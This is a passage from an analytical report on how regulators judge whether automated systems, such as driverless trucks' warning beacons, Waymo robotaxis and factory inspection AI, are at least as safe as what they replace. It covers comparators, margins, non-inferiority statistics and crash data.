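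Supporters of the application had stressed the danger to a driver who walks back along the road. FMCSA agreed that avoiding the walk was promising but gave it no weight here, since the applicants wanted the exemption for trucks with no driver or with one aboard only for testing. That decision is debatable, because a driverless truck does remove a risk if the alternative is an ordinary truck whose driver has to get out.

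FMCSA's demand for a test without any device was reasonable, but the agency had no such test itself, so it was asking Waymo and Aurora to match a result that nobody had measured. On its research pages, FMCSA acknowledges that it lacks "a baseline level of safety" for comparing an alternative device, because it has too little data on how triangles affect drivers or crashes.

### From the lawsuit to the exemption

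Aurora sued in the federal appeals court in Washington on January 10, 2025, a few months before it planned to start driverless deliveries in Texas, according to CDLLife's *Driverless trucking company takes FMCSA to court in war over warning triangles* (2025). The company argued that the denial "stifles innovation" for no valid or lawful reason, Land Line reported.

The court didn't have to decide, because Aurora announced on October 9, 2025, in *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025) that it had permission to use the beacons and would withdraw the suit. The permission was a waiver, which needs no public comment period. FMCSA (2025) set the waiver to last three months from October 10 and promised to reissue it unless Aurora broke the conditions or a safety problem appeared. Other companies with Level 4 trucks could use the waiver by notifying the agency, and Kodiak Robotics did.

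FMCSA reissued the waiver in January 2026 and again in an April 8 letter (FMCSA, 2026) that extended it to July 9. Waivers are meant to be short, but by then the promise to reissue this one had made it nearly open-ended.

On April 15 the agency published Aurora's request for a five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026) shows that Aurora had added a requirement that the beacon meet a named industry standard for brightness. The company again relied on the two studies from 2022. Its new evidence came from the first three months of the waiver, when 34 trucks travelled more than 500,000 miles and used the beacons for nearly ten hours in total. Aurora reported no faults and no collisions involving a truck that had stopped with its beacons on. It had 109 heavy trucks at the time and expected to have thousands operating under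 the exemption within five years.

One comment quoted by CDLLife objected that a beacon "does not extend the warning zone upstream", towards approaching traffic. OOIDA argued that the evidence did not reflect the range of weather, light, traffic and roads that trucks encounter. The Texas Trucking Association, however, called the beacons at least as effective as the existing devices.

FMCSA's third waiver expired on July 9, and a fourth ran from July 10 until the exemption replaced it. The fourth waiver had been due to expire on October 9. The exemption runs from October 7, 2026, to October 7, 2031, as Cruz (2026) reports in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*. Other companies with equivalent trucks can use it if they notify FMCSA in writing and show that they meet the conditions. The exemption does not cover ordinary trucks.

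Many of the conditions address objections raised in 2024. Companies must mount the beacons at designated points on the cab, meet set brightness levels and provide redundant power. The beacons must come on within five minutes, half the time a driver is allowed for setting out triangles, and stay on alongside the hazard flashers. Each truck may use them only in the area where its developer has validated the driving system, and it may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Companies must file annual reports and tell FMCSA within five days about certain crashes in which the beacons were on or should have been.

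Cruz writes that FMCSA based its finding of equal or greater safety on Aurora's studies and test data combined with these conditions. The agency also stressed that nobody has to leave the truck to place triangles in traffic, a benefit it had given no weight in 2024.

### Which functions the evidence covers

The waiver record is useful mostly for functions that the earlier studies left out. It shows that automated trucks can use the beacons in normal service without an obvious fault. It provides little evidence of whether approaching drivers notice the beacons as early as they would notice triangles, because nobody set out triangles for comparison. Ten hours without a collision is also weak evidence of equal safety, since trucks with triangles would very probably have had no collisions in that time either.

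| Function | Studies from 2022 | Waiver record and 2026 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at a distance | Similar responses to both devices; no test of a truck without either | Brightness levels; no comparison with triangles |
| Warning beyond a curve or hill | Probably gentle curves and one crest; beacons did worse by day on the track | No comparison with triangles |
| Warning at night | Tested in both; slightly fewer responses to beacons in three of four conditions on the interstate | No comparison with triangles |
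| Warning without power from the truck | No test | Redundant power; Aurora reported no power faults |
| Starting in time | People switched the beacons on | Automated trucks used them in service; five-minute limit |
| Clear meaning | 8 out of 10 who answered thought triangles the better signal | No new evidence |
| Working with a tall trailer or an overturned truck | No test | Set mounting points; no test reported |

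Redundant power covers only part of the function in the table's fourth row. A second supply protects against a flat battery or a broken cable, but because both supplies are on the truck, a fire or a violent crash could destroy them, while a triangle 200 feet away would survive.

Curves and hills are the largest gap. None of the conditions that Cruz lists puts a warning before a bend, so the argument for equal safety has to be that approaching drivers will see the beacons in time, or that dangerous bends are rare on the approved routes. The second claim is plausible for long-distance trucks that mostly use interstates, but it would weaken as companies add smaller roads. A test on sharper bends with triangles, beacons and neither device would provide much more evidence on this than further miles on straight highways.

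FMCSA has planned research that could supply the missing baseline. A December 2025 notice (FMCSA, 2025) described an experiment with 256 drivers to measure whether, and how much, warning devices change how people respond to a stopped truck. FMCSA was still seeking clearance from the White House budget office to collect the data. If triangles make little difference, the beacons will have a low standard to meet, and regulators will have to ask what should warn drivers about any stopped truck. If triangles help mainly because they stand well back from the truck, the evidence for the exemption will look much weaker, and FMCSA may have to revoke it.

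## Choosing what to compare with and how much worse still counts as equal

FMCSA approved the beacons without knowing how much triangles help, so it was never clear how good a replacement had to be. A developer with better data still has to choose a comparator and a margin, and the same system can pass or fail depending on those two choices.

### Five possible comparators

Suppose a rule requires workers to check every part a factory makes. The check catches 95 per cent of faulty parts when workers do it as written, but they skip about 16 parts in every 100, so in practice it catches about 80 per cent. An AI system that takes over the check catches 88 per cent.

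The system fails if it is compared with the rule followed perfectly, which is seven points better, but easily passes if it is compared with the rule as workers actually follow it, which is eight points worse. The case for the stricter comparison is that lawmakers meant the public to have the full check, and that a firm shouldn't get an easier test because it supervised its staff badly. But the public has never had the 95 per cent that perfect compliance would give, and refusing the AI system leaves it with 80 per cent.

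Comparing with actual practice is reasonable if practice is unlikely to improve. If a cheap scanner could cut the skipped parts from 16 in 100 to 4, the old check would catch about 91 per cent and beat the AI system. A regulator can also use the industry-wide figure, so that a firm doesn't benefit from its own carelessness.

A competent human falls between these two comparators. This worker never skips a part but gets tired and has off moments, and might catch 90 per cent. The AI system is then two points short, and whether it passes depends on the margin.

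The most demanding comparator is the best available alternative, which here could be the AI system and the workers checking the same parts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 2.4 per cent of faults (12 per cent of 20 per cent), so together they catch 97.6 per cent. But workers may start to rely on the software, which would lower that figure. None of the US exemption tests requires this comparison.

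For equipment, the natural comparison is with a compliant version of the same product, as in US vehicle law. A manufacturer could test its car without pedals against the same car with pedals. That works well for braking, because only the pedals differ. But if the same software drives both cars, the test won't reveal bad driving, because it affects both cars equally. Putting a human driver in the compliant car would let the test compare driving too, but the developer would then have to decide which human to use.

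### Equal on every item or equal overall

A regulator can require the system to match the comparator on every safety function or only overall. US aircraft rules are close to the first approach, and US vehicle law takes the second. Requiring a match on every function protects against losses hidden by gains elsewhere, but it can block a much safer system because of one small weakness. Warning beacons on a stopped truck can be switched on sooner than triangles can be set out, but they may work less well beyond a bend. They could therefore fail a function-by-function test even if they prevented more crashes overall.

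An overall test requires someone to decide how many earlier warnings make up for one driver who comes around a bend with no warning, and a developer who chooses that number can determine whether the system passes.

French law applies its safety test to a metro or tram system as a whole but limits which risks operators can offset against each other. The principle, known as GAME, requires a new or modified system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to existing ones. According to STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French government's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, an operator can make up for weak equipment with better equipment elsewhere or with an operating measure such as a special maintenance rule. The operator can't offset a higher risk of derailments, fires and other accidents that hurt many people at once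 with a lower risk of accidents to individuals, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian.

An operator also can't count the safety gained when people switch from cars to the new tram. STRMTG argues that this would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. Driving is dangerous enough that even a tram with poor safety might pass if that gain counted.

STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the principle to automated road transport. It keeps the ban on credit for travellers who switch and requires developers to make their argument hazard by hazard. They can still offset a weakness with a strength, but they must identify the weakness first.

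### Equal on average, worse for some people

Even when the total is fair, risk can shift from one group to another. Suppose compliant cars in a town injure 100 people a year, 60 inside cars and 40 on foot. Robotaxis replace them and injure 40 people inside cars and 60 on foot. The total is the same, but pedestrians now face 50 per cent more risk, and some of them never ride in a robotaxi.

The smaller a group is, the more easily an average hides its losses. For example, doctors reading scans might find 90 per cent of cancers in every group of patients, while software finds 91 per cent in a group with nine-tenths of the cases and 81 per cent in a group with the remaining tenth. Both find 90 per cent overall, but the software does nine points worse than the doctors in the smaller group and one point better in the larger one.

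The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed, considered the related problem of how to program a car for a crash it cannot avoid. It thought programming a car to injure as few people as possible could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be among the few it harms. This reasoning doesn't apply to the pedestrians in the example, because it is clear in advance which group will lose.

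A developer can deal with this by setting a comparator and a margin for each group, though doing so takes much more data. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes a looser rule, that self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" would still allow some increase.

### Setting the margin

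The US exemption tests don't specify a numerical margin. One is needed because testing can't show that two things are exactly equal, so the developer usually has to propose a margin, and the agency decides whether to accept it.

The margin has to be smaller than the benefit of the replaced process. If only three more drivers in 100 move over for a truck with triangles than for a truck with no warning device, a three-point margin would let a truck with no device pass.

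The same margin can also have very different effects with different comparators. If a check catches 95 per cent of faults, a two-point margin allows misses to rise from 5 in 100 to 7, an increase of 40 per cent. If it catches 80 per cent, the same margin allows misses to rise from 20 to 22, an increase of 10 per cent. Developers should therefore also express the margin as the increase in missed faults, because those are the faults that hurt people.

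The developer needs to fix the margin before the test because it is too easy to justify one afterwards. Someone who already knows that the AI system caught 88 per cent and the competent worker 90 will find reasons why two points is a sensible margin. The developer needs to choose the comparator before the test for the same reason. STRMTG requires developers of automated road transport to name their reference system early, when they settle the principles of the safety demonstration, and an independent assessor reviews the choice.

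### How small losses add up

A margin that is harmless once can greatly reduce safety if developers use it repeatedly. Suppose the factory's AI system, which catches 88 per cent of faults, gets four updates, and the regulator compares each version only with the previous one and allows it to be two percentage points worse. The catch rate can fall to 86, 84, 82 and finally 80 per cent, no better than that of the workers the system replaced, even though every update passed.

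The remedy is to compare every version with a fixed original. If that is the first approved version, with the same two-point margin, no approved update can fall below 86 per cent, and the second update in this example fails. This is easier with software than with people, because the original workers are no longer there to compare with, while a developer can keep the original program and run it on this year's parts alongside the new version.

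Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, studied this problem for medical AI that developers keep updating. They call an update acceptable if it is worse by no more than the margin on every measure and better on at least one. In symbols, where m_k(f) is the score of version f on measure k and ε_k is the margin for that measure, a new version f′ is acceptable if:

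- m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every measure k, and
- m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one.

They use the example of ContaCT, software that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. It flagged 87 per cent of scans with a blockage and cleared 89 per cent of those without one. Suppose the margin is two percentage points, and each update lowers the first figure by two points and raises the second by one. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after four updates the software clears 93 per cent of healthy scans and finds only 79 per cent of blockages.

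Chance adds to the problem, since an update that is worse than the margin allows will sometimes pass the test, and more tests mean more such mistakes. When Feng and colleagues simulated long series of updates, accuracy regularly drifted downwards under simple approval policies. Two policies that limited the rate of bad approvals kept the drift under control and still let most useful updates through. The simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same over time, which hospitals can't count on.

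US medical device law already allows a chain of comparisons. Under a route called 510(k), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and the new device can then be the comparator for the next. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, reports that 1,195 of 1,247 AI-enabled devices reached the market through 510(k). One is WRDensity, software from 2020 that interprets images of breast density. Its chain of comparators leads back to devices without AI, and the FDA's records of that chain stop in 1991.

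Kim argues that small changes build up along these chains and that the route is unsuitable for AI. The evidence that changes build up is mostly about how the system is structured. In a long chain, nobody had to compare the newest device with the oldest, though this does not prove that the newest is less safe.

EU railway law guards against one form of this erosion. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that changes part of a railway must decide whether the change is significant enough for a full risk assessment. In doing so, it must take into account recent safety-related changes that it had judged too small to matter. According to the preamble, these are changes made since the last full assessment or since the regulation took effect (European Commission, 2013). This makes it harder to avoid a full assessment by splitting a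 large change into smaller ones. But the count restarts after each full assessment, so that assessment needs a comparator whose safety has not also declined.

### Four official formulas

Some governments have written the comparator into law or official guidance, and they have chosen quite differently.

The French GAME principle compares a new system with an existing one that provides a similar service. STRMTG accepts a reference system only if it has run for at least two years with a good safety record. The developer must identify where the reference falls short of current technical standards, then fix or justify each gap. The requirement therefore rises as engineering improves, which would not happen if the original comparator stayed fixed. If no comparable system exists, the developer can do a specific safety study.

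The EU regulation also uses a reference system, which must meet four conditions. It must have proved acceptably safe in use, so that it would still be approved today, and it must have similar functions, operating conditions and surroundings. A new system that differs from it must be at least as safe or add safety measures. Railway companies can avoid the comparison by following a recognised code of practice or estimating the risk directly. For direct estimates, the regulation sets a numerical target for some technical failures. A failure that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths is acceptable if it happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. A developer of an AI system with no good comparator might find such a target useful, though it would be very hard to demonstrate that the system meets it.

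The German commission said that licensing automated driving is justified only if it promises less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks", so equal safety is not enough. It accepted that some accidents would remain, provided the overall balance was clearly positive. But "human driving" presumably includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes the standard easier to meet than it sounds.

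The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without these vehicles. This requirement is not yet in force.

A vehicle can meet one requirement without meeting the other. One that drives better than the average motorist but worse than a careful one could improve road safety but fail the first requirement. Careful robotaxis could meet the first but fail the second if they drew passengers away from buses and put more vehicles on the road. The second requirement also appears to allow credit for people who switch from more dangerous transport, which French operators can't claim.

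The table applies the formulas to the factory's AI system, with the workers' check taking the place of the driving or the railway.

| Formula | Comparator | Result required | AI system that catches 88 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| French GAME principle | Existing comparable system with a good record, adjusted for current standards | At least equivalent overall, with limits on offsetting | Passes only if the regulator accepts a check that catches 80 per cent as a reference |
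| EU Regulation 402/2013 | Proven system that would still win approval | At least the same safety level | Same as for the French principle |
| German ethics commission | Human driving | Less harm | Passes, because actual workers catch 80 per cent |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent drivers, and road safety without the vehicles | At least equal to the first and better than the second | Fails the first (90 per cent) and passes the second (80 per cent) |

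The UK formula does not define a careful and competent driver. The consultation paper says that the comparison should be with drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the traffic rules. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines the driver more specifically as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

The UK government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects British trials to be too small for statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and local collision records are unreliable. It proposes to judge vehicles on behaviour instead, including how they control speed and direction, anticipate hazards and interact with other road users. Examiners can assess behaviour before a vehicle goes into service. But there is no obvious way to express a margin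 in terms of behaviour, so much will depend on the examiners' judgement.

### Whether matching humans is enough

In June 2026 the UK government proposed requiring automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow it to require more. Some people had told the government that this was unambitious for machines that don't get tired or drunk, and that a low standard could put the public off. When an earlier government consulted on a similar standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet it.

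Evidence from Waymo partly supports the critics. The consultation paper cites the company's research on 56.7 million driverless miles, which found 85 per cent fewer serious injury crashes than with human drivers. If one company can do this well, a standard that requires only equal safety would let a competitor put a much less safe system on the road. A stricter standard would also leave some room for error if the developer has missed a safety function or a new hazard.

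The main objection to a stricter test is that it keeps the old process in place for longer. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year in some area and an available AI system would injure 80. A stricter test allows at most 50, which developers need three more years to achieve. The delay leads to 60 more injuries. The better system then prevents 30 more injuries a year than the first one would have, so it makes up for the delay in two years, and total injuries are lower from then on.

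This calculation assumes that the first system would never improve. If its developer would have reached 50 within three years anyway, the strict test leads to 60 more injuries with no benefit. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether developers keep improving their systems after approval, and whether regulators can make them. Developers may also need experience on the road to improve, in which case the strict test would slow the progress it is meant to encourage.

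The German commission gave some support to both sides. It required a reduction in harm, but it also thought that introducing automated systems could be an ethical duty if they would prevent harm. It thought, too, that manufacturers must keep improving vehicles they have already delivered, where this is feasible and reasonable. Approving systems early at the level of a competent human and raising the requirement over time would answer much of the critics' objection, but only if the regulator could apply the higher requirement to vehicles already on the road.

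The UK government also had practical reasons for not setting a higher standard. Nobody has defined a level above careful and competent that an examiner could measure, and a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the same standard, so a higher one could mean extra requirements for developers in Britain. These are reasons against a vague higher standard, and they have less force in a field like the factory check, where the regulator can count missed faults and ask for fewer.

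## How much data a claim of equal safety needs

After choosing the comparator and the margin, a developer has to test the system on enough cases to tell whether any shortfall in safety is smaller than the margin. If failures are common, as when inspectors miss faults on a production line, a few thousand cases can be enough. Road deaths are so rare that hundreds of millions of miles may be too few.

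### Why "no significant difference" does not prove equality

Suppose a factory gives its workers 100 faulty parts to check and its AI system another 100. The workers miss 10 and the AI system misses 16. An ordinary significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if both were equally good. Here that is about one time in five, so a statistician would call the difference "not significant", and the factory might wrongly take this as proof that its system is as good as its workers.

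A test of 100 parts each is too small to show that the AI system is as good as the workers. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 3 fewer missed faults in 100 for the AI system to 15 more. The AI system could be as good as the workers, or it could miss more than twice as many faults. Waymo's safety data page gives a similar example. If 30 per cent of a school district's students fail an exam and half of a class of 20 fail it, the class's result is not statistically different from the district's.

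A developer who could pass by finding no difference would also have a reason to keep the test small.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. The tester assumes that the system is worse than the comparator by at least the margin. The system passes only if the data rule this out, meaning that the upper end of the confidence interval for the shortfall is below the margin. With a two-point margin, the factory's system fails, because the interval includes a shortfall of 15 points. Testing fewer parts would widen the interval and make the test harder to pass. Medical researchers often use this kind of test, and did so in a trial of AI support for reading mammograms.

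The number of faulty parts that each method must judge is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (M − D)²

Here p is the share of faults that the workers miss, q is the share that the AI system misses, M is the margin, and D is how much worse the system really is (q − p). The two z values come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates the tester accepts. z₁ is 1.960 for a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a system that is worse by the full margin, and z₂ is 1.282 for a 90 per cent chance of passing a system that should pass (the test's power).

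Suppose the true miss rate is 10 per cent for both the workers and the AI system, and the margin is two percentage points. The z values add up to 3.242, and the square of that is 10.51. The term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the margin squared is 0.0004. So n is 10.51 × 0.18 ÷ 0.0004, or about 4,730 faults for each method and 9,460 in all. In a test of this size, the AI system passes if it misses at most about 37 more faults than the workers do.

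The factory can save a lot of work by having both methods judge the same parts. Only the faults that one catches and the other misses then say anything about which is better, and the formula becomes:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d ÷ M²

where d is the share of faults on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 10 per cent, the factory needs 10.51 × 0.10 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,630 faults in all. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 18 per cent and the factory would need about 4,730, still half as many as with separate parts.

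The number of faults needed depends heavily on the margin and on the system's true miss rate. Halving the margin to one percentage point quadruples the number, to about 18,900 for each method. With the original margin, a system that truly misses 8 per cent of faults needs about 1,070 for each method, while one that misses 11 per cent needs about 19,700 for the same chance of passing. A developer can therefore reduce the testing needed by building a better system.

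### When failures are rare

These formulas work poorly when a system hardly ever fails, but there is a simpler calculation for a system that has not failed at all. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, which is very close to 3 ÷ n. So if a system has handled 3,000 cases without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000.

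The same rule works for hours or miles. Aurora's trucks used their warning beacons for nearly ten hours without a collision, so the collision rate could still be as high as 0.3 per hour, or about one every three hours.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or 0.0000000109 per mile. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

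More realistic assumptions raised the figure, because driverless cars would probably kill somebody eventually. Showing with 80 per cent power that a fleet was 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. They noted, however, that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles if people accepted a small shortfall in safety and expected the cars to be safer than human drivers.

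Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves at the time, so the conclusion was hard to dispute. The larger figures are less reliable than the 275 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For instance, RAND's formula without the power requirement implies that a fleet 80 per cent safer than human drivers could be shown to be safer in 78 million miles, which cannot be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

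Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so claims about them need fewer miles. At the 2013 rates, 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash would have been enough. When safety specialists discussed the report online, the engineer Martyn Thomas pointed out that the cars must also face "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers (*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas, 2016).

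### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and since it drives millions of miles a week, it has very probably passed RAND's 275 million by now. The company compares its crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table come from Waymo's published differences and percentages. They include every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

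| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
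| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

If the human benchmark is exact, Waymo's crash counts give a 95 per cent interval of about 79 to 85 per cent for the reduction in injury crashes. The interval for serious injuries and deaths is wider, at about 85 to 99 per cent, because it is based on three crashes. Even the low ends of these intervals are so far from equality that Waymo would easily pass a non-inferiority test, provided the benchmark is fair.

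The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They counted 64 Waymo crashes serious enough to be reported to the police, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers (95 per cent interval 60 to 75). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89).

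The results for particular types of crash are less certain. Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle only twice, a rate 91 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40 per cent less often, but the interval just includes no difference. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars hit cyclists at a rate 19 per cent higher than human drivers did, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 per cent lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's more recent figures cover over five times as many miles and suggest that its cars injure far fewer cyclists.

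### How fair the comparison is

#### Crashes that people don't report

US regulators required robotaxi companies to report even slight contact for most of the study period, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of crashes with injuries. This difference in reporting makes Waymo look worse in a direct comparison. Its 372 reported driverless crashes on public roads come to 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.1 in police records.

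Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 372 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 308 of them to the police. This judgement is subjective, but Waymo's rate would match the human one only if nearly 140 of the 308 should have been counted. As a check, the researchers looked at whether the companies' reports mentioned the police, and found that 16 per cent of the crashes they had classed as not reportable did. If that share of Waymo's excluded crashes had been left out wrongly, its rate would still be about 44 per cent below the human one.

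Waymo corrects in the other direction by raising the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. The company doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so any human crashes missing from those records make its cars look worse, compared with human drivers, than they are.

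#### Roads, vehicles and drivers

Both studies leave out motorways, where Waymo carried few or no passengers. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the human rate of 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues give for the city. Unreported crashes explain a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because the Teoh figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo worked mostly in the dense centre.

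Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, still 47 per cent below the lower human figure. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because it counts every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-reported crashes for human drivers. It suggests that Waymo is safer, but that the size of its advantage depends heavily on the benchmark.

Newer cars explain little of the gap in insurance claims between Waymo and human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out a study with Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86 and 90 per cent fewer than human drivers of the newest cars.

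Injuries fell partly because some of the cars were empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was inside the Waymo vehicle. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not the car is empty, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes.

The most important criticism is that the benchmark includes bad drivers, an objection that Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes in its title. Waymo says it can't build a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's record therefore supports a claim that it is as safe as actual human drivers, but it is only indirect evidence that it meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver.

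#### Who collects the data

Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind the company's method, but the company publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. NHTSA can also act against companies that misreport. These checks matter because a company may not be truthful about its crashes. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a former rival, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had hit her, and California regulators concluded that Cruise had been less than truthful about it, as Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts.

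Even the IIHS study had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, because no federal rule requires companies to report it. Most of Waymo's competitors publish little or nothing, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. But a company whose crash rate doubled in every category would have the same mix, so this method can't show that anyone is as safe as human drivers.

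#### Software that changes during the count

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. The pooled record describes the average of many versions, so the one on the road today could be better or worse. Despite a good average, the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

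Subtracting older totals from newer ones gives a rough check on whether a safety advantage is holding. At the end of 2025, Waymo reported 544 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over 170.7 million miles, or 3.2 fewer per million miles. Over the next six months, that difference grew by 297 over about 100 million more miles, or 3.0 per million. The advantage barely changed, although a decline could be hidden in these figures if Waymo had moved into areas where human drivers crash more.

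#### Deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to get a statistically significant result for deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles on comparable roads. With so few expected, a single crash can change the conclusion. A fleet's fatal crash rate would be significantly lower than that of human drivers, at the usual 5 per cent level, if it had one fatal crash but not if it had two.

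Which crashes count also matters. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The published figures cover an earlier period. Waymo's method ignores fault, so a crash like this counts against the company if its car was moving with traffic, even if its software could not have prevented the crash.

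### When field data are short

Few developers have Waymo's mileage. A new robotaxi company would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it matches Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 such crashes per million miles. Developers can supplement their field data in several ways, but each can mislead.

**Planted faults** help when real ones are scarce. If one part in 200 is faulty, the factory has to check about 526,000 ordinary parts to find the 2,630 faults it needs. Its testers can instead slip in parts they know are faulty. But they can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of, and if the developer trained its system on the same kinds, the system will look better than it is. The workers can also look better than they are, because people tend to catch more faults when they see them often. Planting faults rarely and keeping the developer from seeing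 them beforehand helps.

The factory can also run the AI system beside the workers without acting on its decisions. Both then judge the same parts, which suits the paired test, and a mistake by the system harms nobody. But the factory still needs to find out which parts are really faulty. Suppose there are 1,000 faults, of which both methods catch 850, each alone catches 50 and both miss 50. If the factory investigates only the disagreements, it learns of 950 faults, and each method appears to miss about 5 per cent when it really misses 10. An independent check of the parts that both passed would reveal the rest. In driving, such a trial also can't show what would have happened if the software had been in control, because other drivers react to what a car does.

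Simulation can fill that gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about dangers that human drivers create, but it does not cover crashes that only a machine would cause, because these are missing from records of human crashes. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian may be an example. Simulated road users may also behave more predictably than real people.

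Near misses and minor crashes are much more common than serious ones, so they give an answer sooner. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company judged that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor events. A developer who uses these events as a substitute for serious crashes has to assume a stable ratio between the two, and a machine's ratio can differ from a person's. In Waymo's benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. That ratio predicts about 10 serious crashes among the company's 183 injury crashes, but there were 3. Here the assumption overestimated serious crashes, but it would underestimate them for a system that rarely has minor crashes and occasionally has severe ones.

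The definition of a near miss also varies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles in one public database, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The similarity means little because the database includes near misses and software faults, and the rate divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

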